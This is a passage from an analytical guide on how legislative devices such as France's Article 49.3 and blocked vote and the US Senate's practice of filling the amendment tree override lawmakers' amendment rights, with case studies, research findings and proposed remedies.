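An ordinance changes what happens when approvers do nothing. Suppose the government introduced its bill at 90 and the chamber has amended it to 50. If the deadline passes, 90 takes effect, and the moderates end up 40 points from their ideal without having voted for anything. They can prevent this only by rejecting the bill for good before then. But the Assembly holds its final vote only when the government asks for it, so a government that expected to lose could let the deadline pass.

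Deputies could still censure the government afterwards, but the ordinance would stay in force even if the government fell. Under Article 49.3, a successful censure motion also stops the bill. It is unclear whether deputies could challenge the ordinance in court. Mathieu Carpentier, whose studies of Article 49.3 are cited in the previous check, called the question very complex and told LCP that nobody even knew which court would hear the case.

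The main drawback for the government is that an ordinance would probably tie it to its first offer. It could not then add the measures it had announced since October in response to student protests, or any concession that might persuade a party not to censure it. Gérard Larcher, the president of the Senate, warned mayors in November that ordinances would mean "the government's initial copy". Lecornu told the same audience that nobody had ever meant that text to be final. In December he said some of the text's provisions were already out of date, and by then LCP thought ordinances increasingly unlikely. Article 49.3 suits a government better when it needs to adjust its text until a party will tolerate it.

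Lecornu also consulted the Council of State, the government's legal adviser, about a special law that would carry existing spending into the new year if no budget passed in time.

### The Duplomb bill

In the budget debate, deputies rejected a bill that none of them supported, and their amendments were lost with it. In May 2025, supporters of a farm bill voted to reject it in the Assembly so that it could skip the amendment debate there and still pass.

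Two senators, Laurent Duplomb and Franck Menonville, had written the bill to relax several farming rules. Its most disputed clause would have allowed farmers, under certain conditions, to use acetamiprid, an insecticide that France had banned in 2018. The Senate passed the bill in January 2025. When it reached the floor of the Assembly on 26 May, it faced about 3,500 amendments, most of them from the Greens and the radical left.

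Julien Dive, the deputy steering the bill through the Assembly, supported it but moved to reject it before debate on its articles began. The Assembly agreed by 274 votes to 121. The government had chosen an accelerated procedure, under which a joint committee can meet after a single reading in each chamber. The rejection counted as the Assembly's reading, so the bill went straight to the joint committee with the Senate's text still under consideration and no amendments from the Assembly floor. The committee agreed on a version on 30 June, and the Assembly approved it on 8 July by 316 to 223. That was the full Assembly's only vote on the bill's contents, and deputies had to accept or reject the text whole.

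The bill's supporters argued that its opponents had filed so many amendments in order to prevent a vote. That may well be right, but the motion disposed of every amendment, including any meant to improve the bill.

In the worked example, suppose the Senate has passed a text at 80. The 45 deputies who like it cannot win a rejection vote alone if everyone else sees what they are doing. They need the six moderates, who would give up an amendment to 50 that they could win. The moderates might agree if they thought that the debate would otherwise never finish and that the joint committee would offer them something better than 80. As with a full amendment tree, the manoeuvre works only if members who would gain from an open debate vote to close it.

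Opponents challenged the law before the Constitutional Council, arguing among other things that its supporters had misused the motion and deprived deputies of their right to amend. In Decision 2025-891 DC of 7 August 2025, the Council rejected the procedural complaint. It struck down the clause on acetamiprid, which opponents disliked most, but for violating the Charter for the Environment, which is part of the constitution.

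### How to apply the test

The basic test is to compare the approvers' amended text with the enacted text. For each amendment that passed, a reader can check whether its content is in the final version and, if not, find out who removed it and at which stage. An amendment may be missing because the approvers changed their minds or traded it for another in negotiations. The right to amend still worked if they had a separate vote on the removal, but not if the proposer left the amendment out of a text that nobody could change.

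As with the blocked vote, the amendments the proposer opposed are the most informative, since corrections of drafting errors survive easily. The comparison also needs a third column for the original text. If the 2027 budget ends with a surtax worth 5 billion euros, the final text will differ from the government's proposal because of a change made by the Senate, and it will contain nothing from the Assembly's vote to abolish the tax.

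Comparing the amended text with the final text can mislead in two ways. When members expect the final stage to erase their amendments, they can vote for things they would not want enacted, so a large gap between the texts may exaggerate what they lost. The comparison also misses what members lost when a committee or government has a later veto and they trim their amendments to fit it, because everything they adopt then survives, as the amendment to 30 did.

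A reader who has only the rules, or whose bill is still pending, can still check what happens if the final vote fails. If existing law stays in force, the proposer can ignore the amendments as long as its own text is a little better than existing law. The proposer can't ignore them if the amended text takes effect instead.

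## Judge the effect of a device and the case for using it

Someone who has found a neutralizing device with the four checks still has to work out what it did and whether the proposer had a good reason to use it. The device may have changed nothing, if the amendments it blocked would have lost anyway. It may also have improved the outcome, if opponents would otherwise have delayed a popular bill until it died.

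### What would have happened without it

The effect of a device is the difference between the result with it and the result without it. Here are four cases from the worked example, with existing law at 20 and a deciding approver who wants 50:

| Case | Result without the device | Result with it | Did the proposer use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A majority leader fills the tree on a bill at 70 | 50 | 70 | Yes |
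| Members settle for 85 to avoid a confidence vote | 50 | 85 | No |
| The bill is already at 50 and every amendment would lose | 50 | 50 | Yes |
| Opponents would have delayed a bill at 50 until it died | 20 | 50 | Yes |

Counting uses gives a total of three and misses the confidence vote that never took place, which moved policy furthest from what the approver wanted. It also hides the differences among the three counted cases, since the device left the approver 20 points worse off in one, made no difference in another and left the approver 30 points better off in the last.

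Counts of blocked amendments can also mislead, because a member who expects a refusal may not bother to ask. Leaders can therefore tighten their control while the number of refusals falls. US senators of both parties now offer fewer amendments than they used to, and Wallner says this is partly because they almost always need permission.

Comparing bills on which a device was used with bills on which it was not can also mislead, because proposers choose when to use one. Suppose that, without a device, 95 per cent of a government's supporters vote with it on easy bills and 70 per cent on divisive ones. The government uses a device only on the divisive bills, and this raises support there to 80 per cent. Comparing the two groups of bills would make the device appear to lower support by 15 points, although it raised support on the divisive bills by ten.

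The best evidence of a device's effect comes from a chamber that decides the same question twice, once with the device and once without. The British votes on the Maastricht Treaty in 1993 come close. John Major lost the first, then made the second a question of confidence and won it with his policy unchanged. Such pairs are rare, so the evidence is more often a vote on the excluded amendment in some other setting, or an admission by the proposer's side that it expected to lose.

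### Which bills meet the French procedures

Huber (1992), in *Restrictive Legislative Procedures in France and the United States*, used formal models of Congress and earlier research on the National Assembly to derive and test six hypotheses about when French governments use the blocked vote and Article 49.3. He found that governments used the two procedures on bills that hand out benefits or cut across several committees' subjects, which are also the kinds of bills that often get closed rules in the US House. Use also depended strongly on whether the government had a majority. Huber took this as a sign that the procedures preserve agreements between parties.

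The pattern also appears outside France. In a comparison of 512 bills across 17 parliamentary democracies, 80 (about one in six) faced a limit on amendments, a time limit or a confidence vote. *Restrictive Legislative Procedures and Coalition Support in France* (Godbout and Foucault, 2015) reports a comparative analysis by Herbert Döring, who found that governments limited amendments more often when they lacked a majority or the proposal was complex.

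This research shows where governments use restrictive procedures, but not what would have happened to the same bills without them. The figure of one in six also doesn't mean that members amended the other bills freely, since they may have reduced their demands in advance.

According to Godbout and Foucault, nobody had directly measured whether the French procedures hold a governing majority together. They examined the Assembly's recorded votes from 1958 to 2012. Article 49.3 made deputies more likely to support the government, but only when its majority was small. Blocked votes were generally associated with lower unity among government supporters. Godbout and Foucault attribute this to changes in the make-up of majorities over time.

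Governments may use blocked votes when their supporters are already divided, as in the example above. That would explain the result for blocked votes, so it doesn't show that the procedure causes division. The result for Article 49.3 is more informative, but many uses met no censure motion, so there was no vote in which to measure support. Both results also concern only whether deputies voted together. They don't show whether a government kept its supporters united by giving them the text they wanted or by forcing its own text on them.

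### Studies of the US Congress

For most major bills, the US House votes on a special rule that sets the terms of debate, including which amendments members may offer. Monroe and Robinson (2008) concluded that restrictive rules move results away from what the median member prefers and in the majority party's favor.

That conclusion depends on knowing where a bill lies, which researchers often have to infer from the final vote. If members dislike distance equally in both directions, a member midway between the bill and existing law is indifferent between them. With existing law at 20, a bill at 80 should split the chamber at 50, and a bill at 50 should split it at 35. A higher dividing line suggests a higher bill. But a bill at 60 also splits the chamber at 50 if existing law is at 40, so researchers can't locate the bill from the dividing line alone.

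*The Cost of Majority‐Party Bias* notes that scholars have often lacked the data to do more than sort House rules into open and restrictive, though very few rules are purely open or purely closed. Most are "structured" and allow some amendments. A rule that admits the amendment to 50 and one that admits only trivial changes could therefore both count as restrictive.

*The Effects of Amendments* (Den Hartog and Monroe 2011) tests whether Senate majority leaders can keep out the amendments that would hurt their party most. A party is "rolled" when most of its members oppose something that passes anyway. The chapter examines whether a party that is rolled on an amendment is then more likely to be rolled on the whole bill. If majority leaders can keep out the most harmful amendments, this should happen less to the majority party than to the minority. The chapter is part of a book arguing that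 the majority party has an advantage in setting the Senate's agenda. Den Hartog and Monroe had already shown that leaders dispose of many unwanted amendments, but they recognized that some important ones might still get through.

The test covers only bills that the Senate passed, so it leaves out cases such as the 2014 unemployment insurance bill, S. 1845, where the leader blocked amendments and the bill then failed.

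Chaturvedi (2017), in *Filling the Amendment Tree*, a conference paper that became a journal article in 2018, looked at what a full tree does to moderates. He searched for bills from 2009 to 2014 on which Harry Reid had offered trivial amendments, and found 25. He then compared the 15 most moderate senators in each party with their colleagues. The table shows how often Democrats voted with their party's majority on those bills:

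| Congress | Moderate Democrats | Other Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| 2009–10 | 61.3% | 69.6% |
| 2011–12 | 70.7% | 73.9% |
| 2013–14 | 99.4% | 97.8% |

Only the first gap is statistically significant. Chaturvedi concludes that filling the tree made the voting records of moderate Democrats more like everyone else's. This could be because a senator who can't vote on amendments has fewer chances to differ from the party.

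The table is weak evidence for it, however. Every bill listed had a full tree, so there are no open bills for comparison. The Democratic majority also shrank after 2010, which changed the membership of both groups and left leaders less able to let members vote against the party. In Chaturvedi's figures for all Senate votes, moderates in the majority party voted with it 83 per cent of the time in 2003–04, under Bill Frist, and 81 per cent in Reid's first two Congresses as leader. His list also omits S. 1845, on which Reid filled the tree twice.

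He also counted the amendments that senators submitted for printing, which they can do even when the tree is full. Moderate Democrats submitted about as many as other Democrats, and moderate Republicans slightly fewer than conservative ones. Submitting an amendment takes almost no effort, so one might expect moderates to have submitted more if they had badly wanted to show voters that they differed from their leaders. But an amendment that will never reach a vote does little to show voters that difference.

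### The obstruction defense

Reid defended his treatment of S. 1845 by describing the amendments Republicans had prepared. In remarks that Chaturvedi quotes, he said that more than two dozen dealt with President Obama's health law and that others attacked environmental protection. He argued that their purpose was to kill the unemployment benefits.

An amendment can defeat a bill that most members support, even when the amendment itself wins a majority. Suppose 60 of 100 senators support a bill and 40 want no bill at all. An opponent offers an amendment on another subject that is popular in some states. It passes 55 to 45, with votes from the 40 opponents and 15 supporters who are afraid to oppose it. Twenty of the remaining supporters can't accept the amended bill, so it fails 40 to 60. The Senate ends up with no bill, although 60 senators preferred the original bill to none. A leader who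 blocked this kind of amendment, known as a poison pill, would be protecting that majority.

But Reid blocked all amendments, including ones plainly about unemployment benefits, such as Pat Toomey's proposal to stop paying them to people with very high incomes. The floor also matters more to the minority than to the majority. As Legislative Procedure notes, committees are less likely to include minority proposals in a bill, especially in recent decades, so a leader who closes the floor takes away the minority's main chance to change the bill.

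Leaders also want to spare their members embarrassing votes. Wallner thinks filling the tree achieves at least that, even if the bill fails. A vote is embarrassing when a senator's party and constituents want different things, which is also when constituents have the most reason to want to know how the senator would vote. The embarrassment can be manufactured, for example through an amendment with a misleading title, or it can be the ordinary discomfort of having to choose.

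Limited time is a better argument. When Mitch McConnell opened a bill on the Keystone XL pipeline to amendments in 2015, senators filed nearly 300, and no chamber could debate that many on every bill. But ending a debate doesn't require the proposer to choose the text. In the last case of the first table, opponents were blocking a bill at 50, and the device let the chamber pass it. Their delay justified holding a vote, but it would not have justified using the device to bring a bill at 80, which would have left the deciding approver no better off than under existing law.

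Alcaraz (2016), in *L'article 49, alinéa 3, de la Constitution du 4 octobre 1958*, defends Article 49.3 on the wider ground of stability. Earlier French parliaments brought down governments over minor texts without agreeing on any alternative. He thinks the article's ultimatum can reunite a worn-out majority, but acknowledges that the need for it became less obvious once elections regularly produced majorities for the president.

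The need for stability has grown again since 2022, because no side has had an absolute majority. But stability is a stronger reason to make governments hard to remove than to let them decide which of the deputies' amendments go into a bill.

### Texts that nobody supports

A proposer can also argue that someone has to keep a text coherent. The Assembly unanimously rejected its own version of the 2027 budget, which shows that a series of successful amendments can produce a bill no party will vote for. A government that selects amendments for a blocked vote can leave out those that contradict one another or together cost too much.

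This is a real advantage, but the deputies were able to reject the incoherent text themselves and only lacked a way to assemble a better one. A government that uses a device supplies its own version, which need not be the coherent version closest to what members wanted. If several coherent texts could pass, including one at 50 and one at 80, a proposer who wants 90 will choose 80. The government's version can also combine clauses that a majority would reject individually.

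### A majority that ties its own hands

Members sometimes do better by giving up the right to amend. In an earlier example, a committee that wanted policy at 25 held back its bill because the chamber would have amended it to 50. If the chamber could have promised not to amend the bill, the committee would have released it, and policy would have moved from 20 to 25. Members could vote for a closed rule to get this small gain.

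Diermeier, Prato and Vlaicu describe two other explanations for closed rules. One is that they protect trades between committees from members who would take their side of a deal and then vote against the other. It is unclear why a majority would agree to protect these trades, since they can benefit the committees at the expense of the legislature as a whole. The other explanation is that closed rules encourage committees to gather and share information, because a committee has more reason to do this work if it knows the chamber won't rewrite its bill.

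The defense also depends on the majority's consent. Brookings' *A primer on self-executing rules* explains that leaders in the US House need a majority of the chamber to support a restrictive rule. Members who vote for one know which bill it covers. A French minister can impose a single vote on a text without the chamber's approval, and a US Senate leader can fill the tree without it. A Senate majority could keep voting to reopen the tree, so not doing so implies some consent. French deputies and senators cannot lift a blocked vote, so their silence is much weaker evidence of consent.

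### Bargains inside the governing majority

Huber's 1996 book gives a more sympathetic account of the French procedures. Its chapter *Restrictive procedures and bargaining among parties* examines them as tools for settling disputes among the government's own supporters. Two parties may trade concessions, and both lose if the chamber can amend individual parts of the deal. The chapter also considers whether the procedures help a government finish such a deal when time is short.

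The earlier example, in which two clauses each fail by 70 to 30 but pass together by 60 to 40, shows why the parties might want a blocked vote. The 60 members who back the package form two groups of 30, one for each clause, and every one of them gains two points overall. If the clauses were voted on separately, each group would be tempted to vote against the one it disliked, so neither could rely on the other. The blocked vote holds both groups to the deal by putting the two clauses to a single vote.

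The other 40 members lose two points each, but a majority is entitled to pass laws that a minority dislikes. A more serious objection is that a government can use the same procedure to impose a package that its supporters never accepted. Huber's evidence from 1992 does not distinguish well between protecting a bargain and imposing a package. Both explanations predict that governments without a secure majority will use the procedure more, because they have more bargains to protect and more reluctant supporters to override. It would help to know whether the parties announced a deal before the government acted, and whether the final text matched it.

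### What use costs the proposer

A majority leader who fills the tree gives other senators a reason to filibuster the motion to take up the next bill, because they expect no chance to amend it once debate begins. The Republicans who had voted to open debate on S. 1845 had less reason to trust a later invitation to do the same.

It is hard to tell how often senators retaliate this way, because opponents of a bill would try to stop it anyway and each side presents its own tactics as a response to the other's. The filibuster accounts for a significant share of the failures on majority parties' agendas since the Reagan years, but there is no sign that this share has grown since the 1980s. Leaders now fill the tree much more often, so if doing so provoked retaliation on a large scale, we would expect some increase.

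Filling the tree can also hurt the proposer's allies. Brookings notes that members of the majority party occasionally join the minority in objecting to a full tree. Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, complained in 2014 that he had got more done on the House floor in the minority than in the Senate majority. That autumn, opponents attacked two moderate Democratic senators, Mark Pryor and Mark Begich, for voting with their party, and both lost their seats. Chaturvedi thinks filling the tree made such attacks easier, but notes that the president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections.

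The loss of public approval is better documented, at least for France. *Executive Accountability Beyond Outcomes* (Becher and Brouard, 2019) reports a June 2016 experiment in which more than 19,000 respondents judged an imaginary future prime minister. Each read a short description that gave the prime minister's party, a policy (raising the wealth tax or limiting the number of refugees), and whether the prime minister passed it by an ordinary vote, passed it with Article 49.3 or withdrew it. The researchers varied all three at random, which avoids the problem that real prime ministers choose when to use Article 49.3.

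On a scale from 0 to 1, satisfaction was 0.084 lower (about 16 per cent) when the prime minister used Article 49.3 than when the same policy passed by a vote. It was 0.13 lower when the bill was withdrawn, so satisfaction was on average 0.048 higher with Article 49.3 than with withdrawal. The drop from using Article 49.3 was about as large among people who liked the policy, and among supporters of the prime minister's party, as among everyone else.

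Another experiment, with about 15,600 respondents in spring 2017, added the option of proposing nothing. On average, proposing nothing was about as unpopular as using Article 49.3. Using the article left the prime minister worse off than proposing nothing when unemployment was steady, but better off when unemployment was rising.

A 2019 follow-up with 2,070 new respondents examined why satisfaction fell. Article 49.3 lowered respondents' view of how well French democracy works, but did not clearly change their view of the prime minister's competence. Becher and Brouard estimate that the lower view of democracy explains about 65 per cent of the fall in satisfaction. This estimate needs stronger assumptions than the others, because the researchers could not assign views of democracy at random.

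The November 2016 experiment bears most directly on the obstruction defense. Each of its 6,438 respondents read that the prime minister faced dissent in the governing majority, mass street protests, or thousands of opposition amendments meant to delay the bill. Using Article 49.3 reduced satisfaction in the first two situations, but the reduction was close to zero when the opposition was obstructing the bill. The estimated reduction was almost five times as large with dissent in the majority as with obstruction, but the estimates were imprecise, and chance could explain the difference (*p* = 0.12).

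So the public may well accept the obstruction defense when it believes the opposition is obstructing. Respondents in the experiment were told what the opposition was doing, whereas in a real dispute the two sides would argue about it. All the experiments also measured immediate reactions to imaginary cases, and were run before governments began using the procedure heavily in 2022. People may since have grown used to it, or more tired of it.

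Public disapproval can protect amendments even when no one uses the procedure. In Huber's model, a prime minister who would lose five points to bad publicity accepted 85 instead of forcing through 90. If the loss were ten points, members could hold out for 80.

### Questions to ask about a particular use

The defenses are strongest when a few opponents are stopping a majority from deciding, and weakest when the majority wants an amendment that the proposer dislikes. Five questions help to distinguish the two:

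1. Would any of the excluded amendments have passed? If all of them would have lost, the device saved time or spared members a vote, but it did not suppress a majority.
2. Would the bill still have passed with the amendment in it? If an amendment wins only with the votes of people who then vote against the bill, it may be a poison pill. If the amended bill would also have passed, that excuse fails.
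3. Did the proposer end the debate or also replace the text? A government that keeps the amendments it opposed and lost on has a better claim to be fighting delay. The French government left amendment 2138 alone in 2023, for example, because the blocked vote covered only later articles.
4. When did the proposer act? Reid filled the tree on S. 1845 two days after the Senate agreed to open debate, before it had voted on a single amendment. Acting after a long debate is easier to defend, although a government can also wait in order to learn how little it must concede.
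5. Did the members whose votes decide the result agree to the restriction, knowing what the text contained? If so, they may be protecting a bargain of their own.

The answers can differ between amendments to the same bill. In 2016 Prime Minister Manuel Valls used Article 49.3 three times on a labor law. Deputies had introduced almost 5,000 amendments, so he could cite obstruction as a reason to cut the debate short. But he also faced rebels in his own party who wanted a different law. Whether he also suppressed a majority depends on whether any of the changes they wanted could have passed with votes from other parties.

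## Choose rules that protect amendment rights

Legislators who object to neutralizing devices have tried to restrict their use through promises between leaders, reserved places for amendments, turn-taking rules, guaranteed votes and constitutional limits. Proposers could still get around most of these remedies, usually on the bills where the devices helped them most.

### Promises between party leaders

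In January 2011 the US Senate's two leaders made a deal. Mitch McConnell, the minority leader, said Republicans would not routinely filibuster the motion that opens debate on a bill, and Harry Reid, the majority leader, said he would not routinely fill the amendment tree. Three weeks earlier, in the Congressional Record (2011), Reid had blamed filibusters for making him fill it more often than he wanted.

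The Senate preferred this bargain to binding rules. The Congressional Research Service's *“First Day” Proceedings and Procedural Change in the Senate* reports that senators voted on three resolutions to change the rules, mainly on cloture, and adopted none.

The bargain did not last. In 2012 Reid filled the tree on several bills and then allowed only certain amendments after a long debate, according to the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank critical of him. The leaders renewed their promises in January 2013, but a year later Reid filled the tree twice on S. 1845.

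Legislative Procedure attributes the failure of these promises to incentives they left unchanged. Part of the problem is that the minority has to act first. By letting debate begin, it gives up much of its leverage before the leader decides whether to keep the other side of the bargain. In the worked example, an open floor brings the bill to 50 and a full tree keeps it at 70, so the leader loses 20 points by keeping the promise. In return, the leader can expect to open debate faster on later bills and avoid a cloture process that takes nearly a week each time. Those gains are worth the loss when the amendments would change little, but not when they would change the result, so the leader has the least reason to keep the promise on the bills where approvers most need it.

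The wording was also easy to evade, since "routinely" doesn't specify a number. In February 2021, with the Senate divided 50 to 50, the new majority leader, Chuck Schumer, said he opposed filling the tree unless "dilatory measures" left no alternative, which left him to judge which tactics were dilatory. McConnell replied that such assurances should reduce the need for cloture on opening debate. Rybicki (2021) points out in *The Senate Powersharing Agreement of the 117th Congress (S.Res. 27)* that senators have no formal remedy if leaders depart from statements like these.

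One restriction adopted that day was enforceable, because any senator could object to a breach. It barred anyone from filing for cloture on a bill during its first 12 hours of debate. But it restricted only the timing of cloture, so a leader could still fill the tree in the first few minutes and wait out the 12 hours.

An earlier promise worked better. In January 2001, also in an evenly divided Senate, both leaders said that neither they nor their deputies would offer consecutive amendments to fill the tree and shut out either side. Trent Lott had filled it nine times in the previous two years, but neither leader did so in the five months the promise lasted. It named a specific act and made no exceptions, so a breach would have been obvious. The even split may have mattered more, because either leader could expect to be in the minority soon. The majority did change hands in June 2001, when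 one senator left the Republican Party.

### Four reserved amendments

In 2013 the leaders put part of their bargain into a standing order, S. Res. 15, which has the force of a rule but does not amend the permanent rules. Ending debate on a change to the permanent rules can take 67 votes, whereas a standing order needs only 60. S. Res. 15 passed 78 to 16, and the Congressional Record's *Amending the Standing Rules and Procedure of the Senate* (2013) gives its text.

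The order created a special motion to open debate on a bill. Senators could debate the motion for up to four hours and then decided it by simple majority, so the minority could not filibuster it. In exchange, the order reserved the first and third amendments to the bill for the minority and the second and fourth for the majority. The Senate had to deal with each amendment before the next came up. While one was pending, nobody could amend it or move to send the bill back to committee, which ruled out the layers of amendments Reid later built on S. 1845.

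The order also protected the four amendments after cloture, if their sponsors submitted them on time. If the 30 hours ran out first, a reserved amendment could still come up, with an hour of debate. Amendments unrelated to the bill needed 60 votes, and others needed a simple majority.

In the worked example, the minority could use its first place to move the bill from 70 to 50, and would win by 55 to 45. The order therefore repaired the first check and most of the second. But the Congressional Research Service's *Changes to Senate Procedures at the Start of the 113th Congress* notes that debate on the amendments was unlimited without cloture, so a determined group could keep debating the first to prevent the other three from coming up.

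The majority also had the last of the four amendments. Senators normally cannot amend text that the Senate has already amended, but the order lifted that restriction for the reserved amendments. The majority could use the fourth to remove what the minority had won with the first, though Reid promised not to. When the options lie on a single line, that promise is hardly necessary, because the 55 senators who voted for 50 would also vote against going back to 70. The promise mattered more on a bill with several issues, where a last amendment can win over part of the opposing coalition.

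Mike Lee, a Utah Republican, argued that the right to amend belonged to individual senators and not to the parties. He proposed that after cloture every senator who had not yet offered an amendment could offer one on the bill's subject, even if time had run out. The Senate rejected his proposal.

Nobody used the procedure, so none of these details was ever tested. It applied only to bills brought up through the special motion, and the majority leader, who by custom chooses which motion to use, could still use the ordinary one. The order was in force when Reid brought up S. 1845, but the four reserved amendments did not apply to that bill. Reid had called them a floor for amendments and not a ceiling. Yet his final offer on the bill required 60 votes for every amendment, while the order would have let amendments on the bill's subject pass by simple majority. The order expired at the end of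 that Congress. A similar guarantee would have a better chance of working if it applied to every bill automatically.

### Taking turns

The U.S. Senate already has a turn-taking rule. Under Rule XXII, after cloture no senator may call up more than two amendments until every other senator has had the chance to do the same. The rule does little against a full amendment tree, because the majority leader fills the tree before cloture.

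In April 2026 James Wallner proposed a stricter version for the whole debate. Under it, no senator could call up a second amendment until every other senator had had a chance to offer one. On S. 1845, Reid would have had to stop after his first amendment, leaving places for Rob Portman or Kelly Ayotte. The limit would apply to whoever calls up an amendment, so it would presumably also cover amendments that a leader offers for a colleague, as Reid did for Jack Reed.

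Wallner considered abolishing the leader's priority of recognition but decided against it because he thinks the modern Senate needs it to run in an orderly way. It would also be hard to abolish, because the presiding officer extends it as a courtesy and no written rule requires it. A presiding officer who disliked the change could keep calling on the leader first, and senators could appeal only afterwards. A second amendment from the same senator is easier to police, because anyone can object as soon as the senator offers it.

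A leader could still get around the proposal with the help of two allies. The smallest chart has three places, so the three of them could fill it with one amendment each if the presiding officer called on them in turn. The minority leader, who comes second in the order of recognition, could interrupt them by seeking the floor. Wallner intends "opportunity" to mean that nobody fills the tree before others can act, but he leaves the details to later rulings.

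The blocker amendment is a bigger gap because the leader needs only one. Other senators could still offer amendments, but not in the places that matter.

Turn-taking would not guarantee a vote either. Rybicki notes that when senators cannot agree on what to do with pending amendments, those amendments block others just as a leader's would. According to *Riddicks Cloture Procedure*, the presiding officer can rule out dilatory or off-subject amendments after cloture without waiting for an objection. Wallner's rule would apply before cloture, when the presiding officer cannot do this, and 100 senators with one amendment each could delay a bill for a long time.

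The Senate would also have to adopt the rule. The Congressional Research Service's *Procedures for Considering Changes in Senate Rules* explains that ending debate on a rules change takes two-thirds of those voting, although the Senate can reinterpret its existing rules by setting a precedent. Either way, some members of the majority would have to give their leader less control. In the worked example, those members are the six moderates, who could already reopen the tree under the present rules.

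### Guaranteed votes

Budget reconciliation is a special procedure for bills on taxes and spending. It limits debate, so a bill can pass by simple majority without cloture. When the debate ends, senators can offer as many amendments as they like and demand a vote on each, in a session called a vote-a-rama. The vote-a-rama on the 2025 tax and spending bill broke the record of 44 recorded votes, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big, beautiful vote-a-rama amendments*.

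In June 2026 Republicans used reconciliation for a bill giving nearly $70 billion to immigration enforcement. Much of the argument was about a separate $1.8 billion Justice Department fund to compensate people who said they were victims of political prosecution. Critics called it a slush fund for President Trump's allies.

The Senate voted for about 18 hours. Senate Democrats' *Wrap Up for Thursday, June 4, 2026* (2026) lists recorded votes on 22 amendments and four motions to send the bill back to committee, all of which failed. The Senate adopted only one amendment, Republican Lindsey Graham's substitute for the whole bill, and did so without a recorded vote.

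Seven of the 22 amendments had more votes for than against:

| Sponsor | Subject | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coons | No payments to people convicted of assaulting police on 6 January 2021 | 54 | 45 |
| Merkley | No money for the White House ballroom project without approval by Congress | 53 | 46 |
| Van Hollen | Limits on payments from the fund | 53 | 46 |
| Cassidy | Payments only to police harmed in the 6 January attack, or their families | 52 | 47 |
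| Schiff | Restrictions on the fund | 51 | 48 |
| Hickenlooper | Tina Peters, a former Colorado election official | 51 | 47 |
| Lee | Proof of citizenship and identification for voters | 50 | 49 |

The amendments failed because each broke a budget rule, and waiving such a rule takes 60 votes. The bill passed by 52 to 47, and three of the defeated amendments got more votes than it did.

Roll Call's *Immigration budget bill off to a slow start in Senate* reports that Republican leaders took $1.46 billion of Justice Department money out of the bill. That put amendments about the department's fund outside the bill's subject, so they needed 60 votes instead of a simple majority. Roll Call's *Immigration bill passes without curbs on ‘anti-weaponization’ fund* (2026) recounts that Bill Cassidy, a Louisiana Republican, spent hours with the Senate's parliamentarian but could not find a version that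 could pass with fewer than 60 votes.

The result resembles the 60-vote agreements that leaders offer when the tree is full, but here the leaders could raise the threshold without anyone's consent, just by narrowing the bill until the amendment fell outside its scope.

The seven majorities may overstate support for these changes, because senators could vote for them knowing they would fail. Schumer's motion to send the bill back to committee was the only challenge to the fund that needed just a simple majority, and it lost 49 to 50. Axios (2026) reports that Majority Leader John Thune relied on Cassidy's vote to defeat it, while Jon Husted and Dan Sullivan, two Republicans facing difficult elections, voted for it. But the motion would have effectively killed the bill, so some Republicans who voted against the motion may still have wanted to restrict the fund. Thom Tillis, one of the fund's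 leading Republican critics, said he would not support a Democratic motion.

Five amendments, on subjects such as body cameras for immigration agents, needed only a simple majority, and none got more than 47 votes. The procedure worked as intended for these amendments, since senators got to vote on them and the majority rejected them.

The prospect of forced votes probably achieved more than the votes themselves. In May, after the fund was announced, Republican leaders postponed the session because Democrats were eager to force repeated votes on it. By June the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, had told a House committee that the department was dropping the fund. Leaders had also removed $1 billion for security connected with the ballroom, after several Republican senators objected (CBS News' *Senate to hold "vote-a-rama" on ICE funding ahead of final passage*). The amendment right doesn't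 fully explain these changes, because leaders also needed those senators' votes to pass the bill.

The open session also showed that the SAVE America Act lacked even a simple majority, which a full amendment tree had hidden. When Graham offered the text, which the Senate had debated in March, it failed 48 to 50, with four Republicans voting against it.

The House passed the Senate's text on 9 June by 214 to 212, according to Roll Call's *GOP immigration funding bill clears House, heads to Trump* (2026). *Trump signs bill giving nearly $70B to his immigration enforcement agenda* (Superville and Binkley, 2026) reports that Trump signed the bill the next day and that it dealt only with immigration enforcement. None of the 22 amendments had passed, and the law did not forbid the fund.

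### A cap on Article 49.3

Until 2008 a French prime minister could use Article 49.3 on any bill, as often as necessary. A constitutional reform that year limited it to state budget bills, social security budget bills and one other bill per parliamentary session. Within those limits, deputies still have to bring down the government to reject a bill.

Use was low for the next 14 years. In *Pour un article 49 respectueux de la représentation nationale*, a parliamentary report on a proposal to repeal the procedure, Iordanoff (2024) counts no uses in the Assembly of 2007 to 2012, six in the next Assembly and one in the Assembly after that. This is weak evidence that the cap worked, because the procedure also went unused between 1997 and 2002, when no cap existed. Most governments in those years had majorities and less need of the procedure.

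The better test came after the 2022 elections, when the government lost its majority. Élisabeth Borne used Article 49.3 23 times in under two years, on six texts. Four were annual budgets, which accounted for 20 of the uses. The other two were the 2023 pension reform and a multi-year public finance plan. Michel Rocard, who also lacked a majority but faced no cap, had used it on 12 texts in three years. Borne used it on about as many texts per year, but only the public finance plan had to count toward the cap of one other bill. So the cap seems to have kept governments from using the procedure on most ordinary laws, without making its use rare.

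It also gave governments a reason to put other policies into budgets. The pension reform could have been an ordinary bill, and Iordanoff thinks the cap was probably one reason Borne's government put it in a budget bill instead. The Constitutional Council held that this choice did not in itself break any constitutional requirement. It checked only that the provisions belonged to a category allowed in such a bill, and declined to second-guess the government's preference.

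The single allowance can also cover a bill from its first reading to its last, because using Article 49.3 at every reading of the same bill counts as one use. The cap doesn't limit how early the government can use the procedure. In 2015 Manuel Valls let the Assembly debate an economic bill for 28 sittings before he used it. Borne used it earlier and earlier in the first reading of budgets, sometimes before deputies had debated the amendments.

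Iordanoff, a Green deputy, argued that the procedure should be repealed because it lets a minority government avoid building a coalition. The proposal would also have required each new prime minister to ask the Assembly for a vote of confidence, in the hope of forcing parties to agree on a program first. The Assembly's law committee rejected both parts in March 2024.

Repeal would remove the formal link between a bill and the government's survival, but a prime minister could still threaten to resign, or a president to dissolve the Assembly, if deputies voted a bill down. The government would also keep the blocked vote, which Iordanoff says was designed to deal with obstruction. In the worked example, a government that responded to repeal by using the blocked vote would get 80 instead of 90, so the deciding approver would recover only 10 of the 40 points.

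### Which gaps stay open

The last row of the table is the rule from the previous check. Under that rule, if the approvers refuse the final text, their amended text takes effect. "No change" means that the remedy leaves the gap as it was.

| Remedy | Can others offer amendments? | Do amendments get a fair vote? | What does refusal cost? | Do adopted amendments survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
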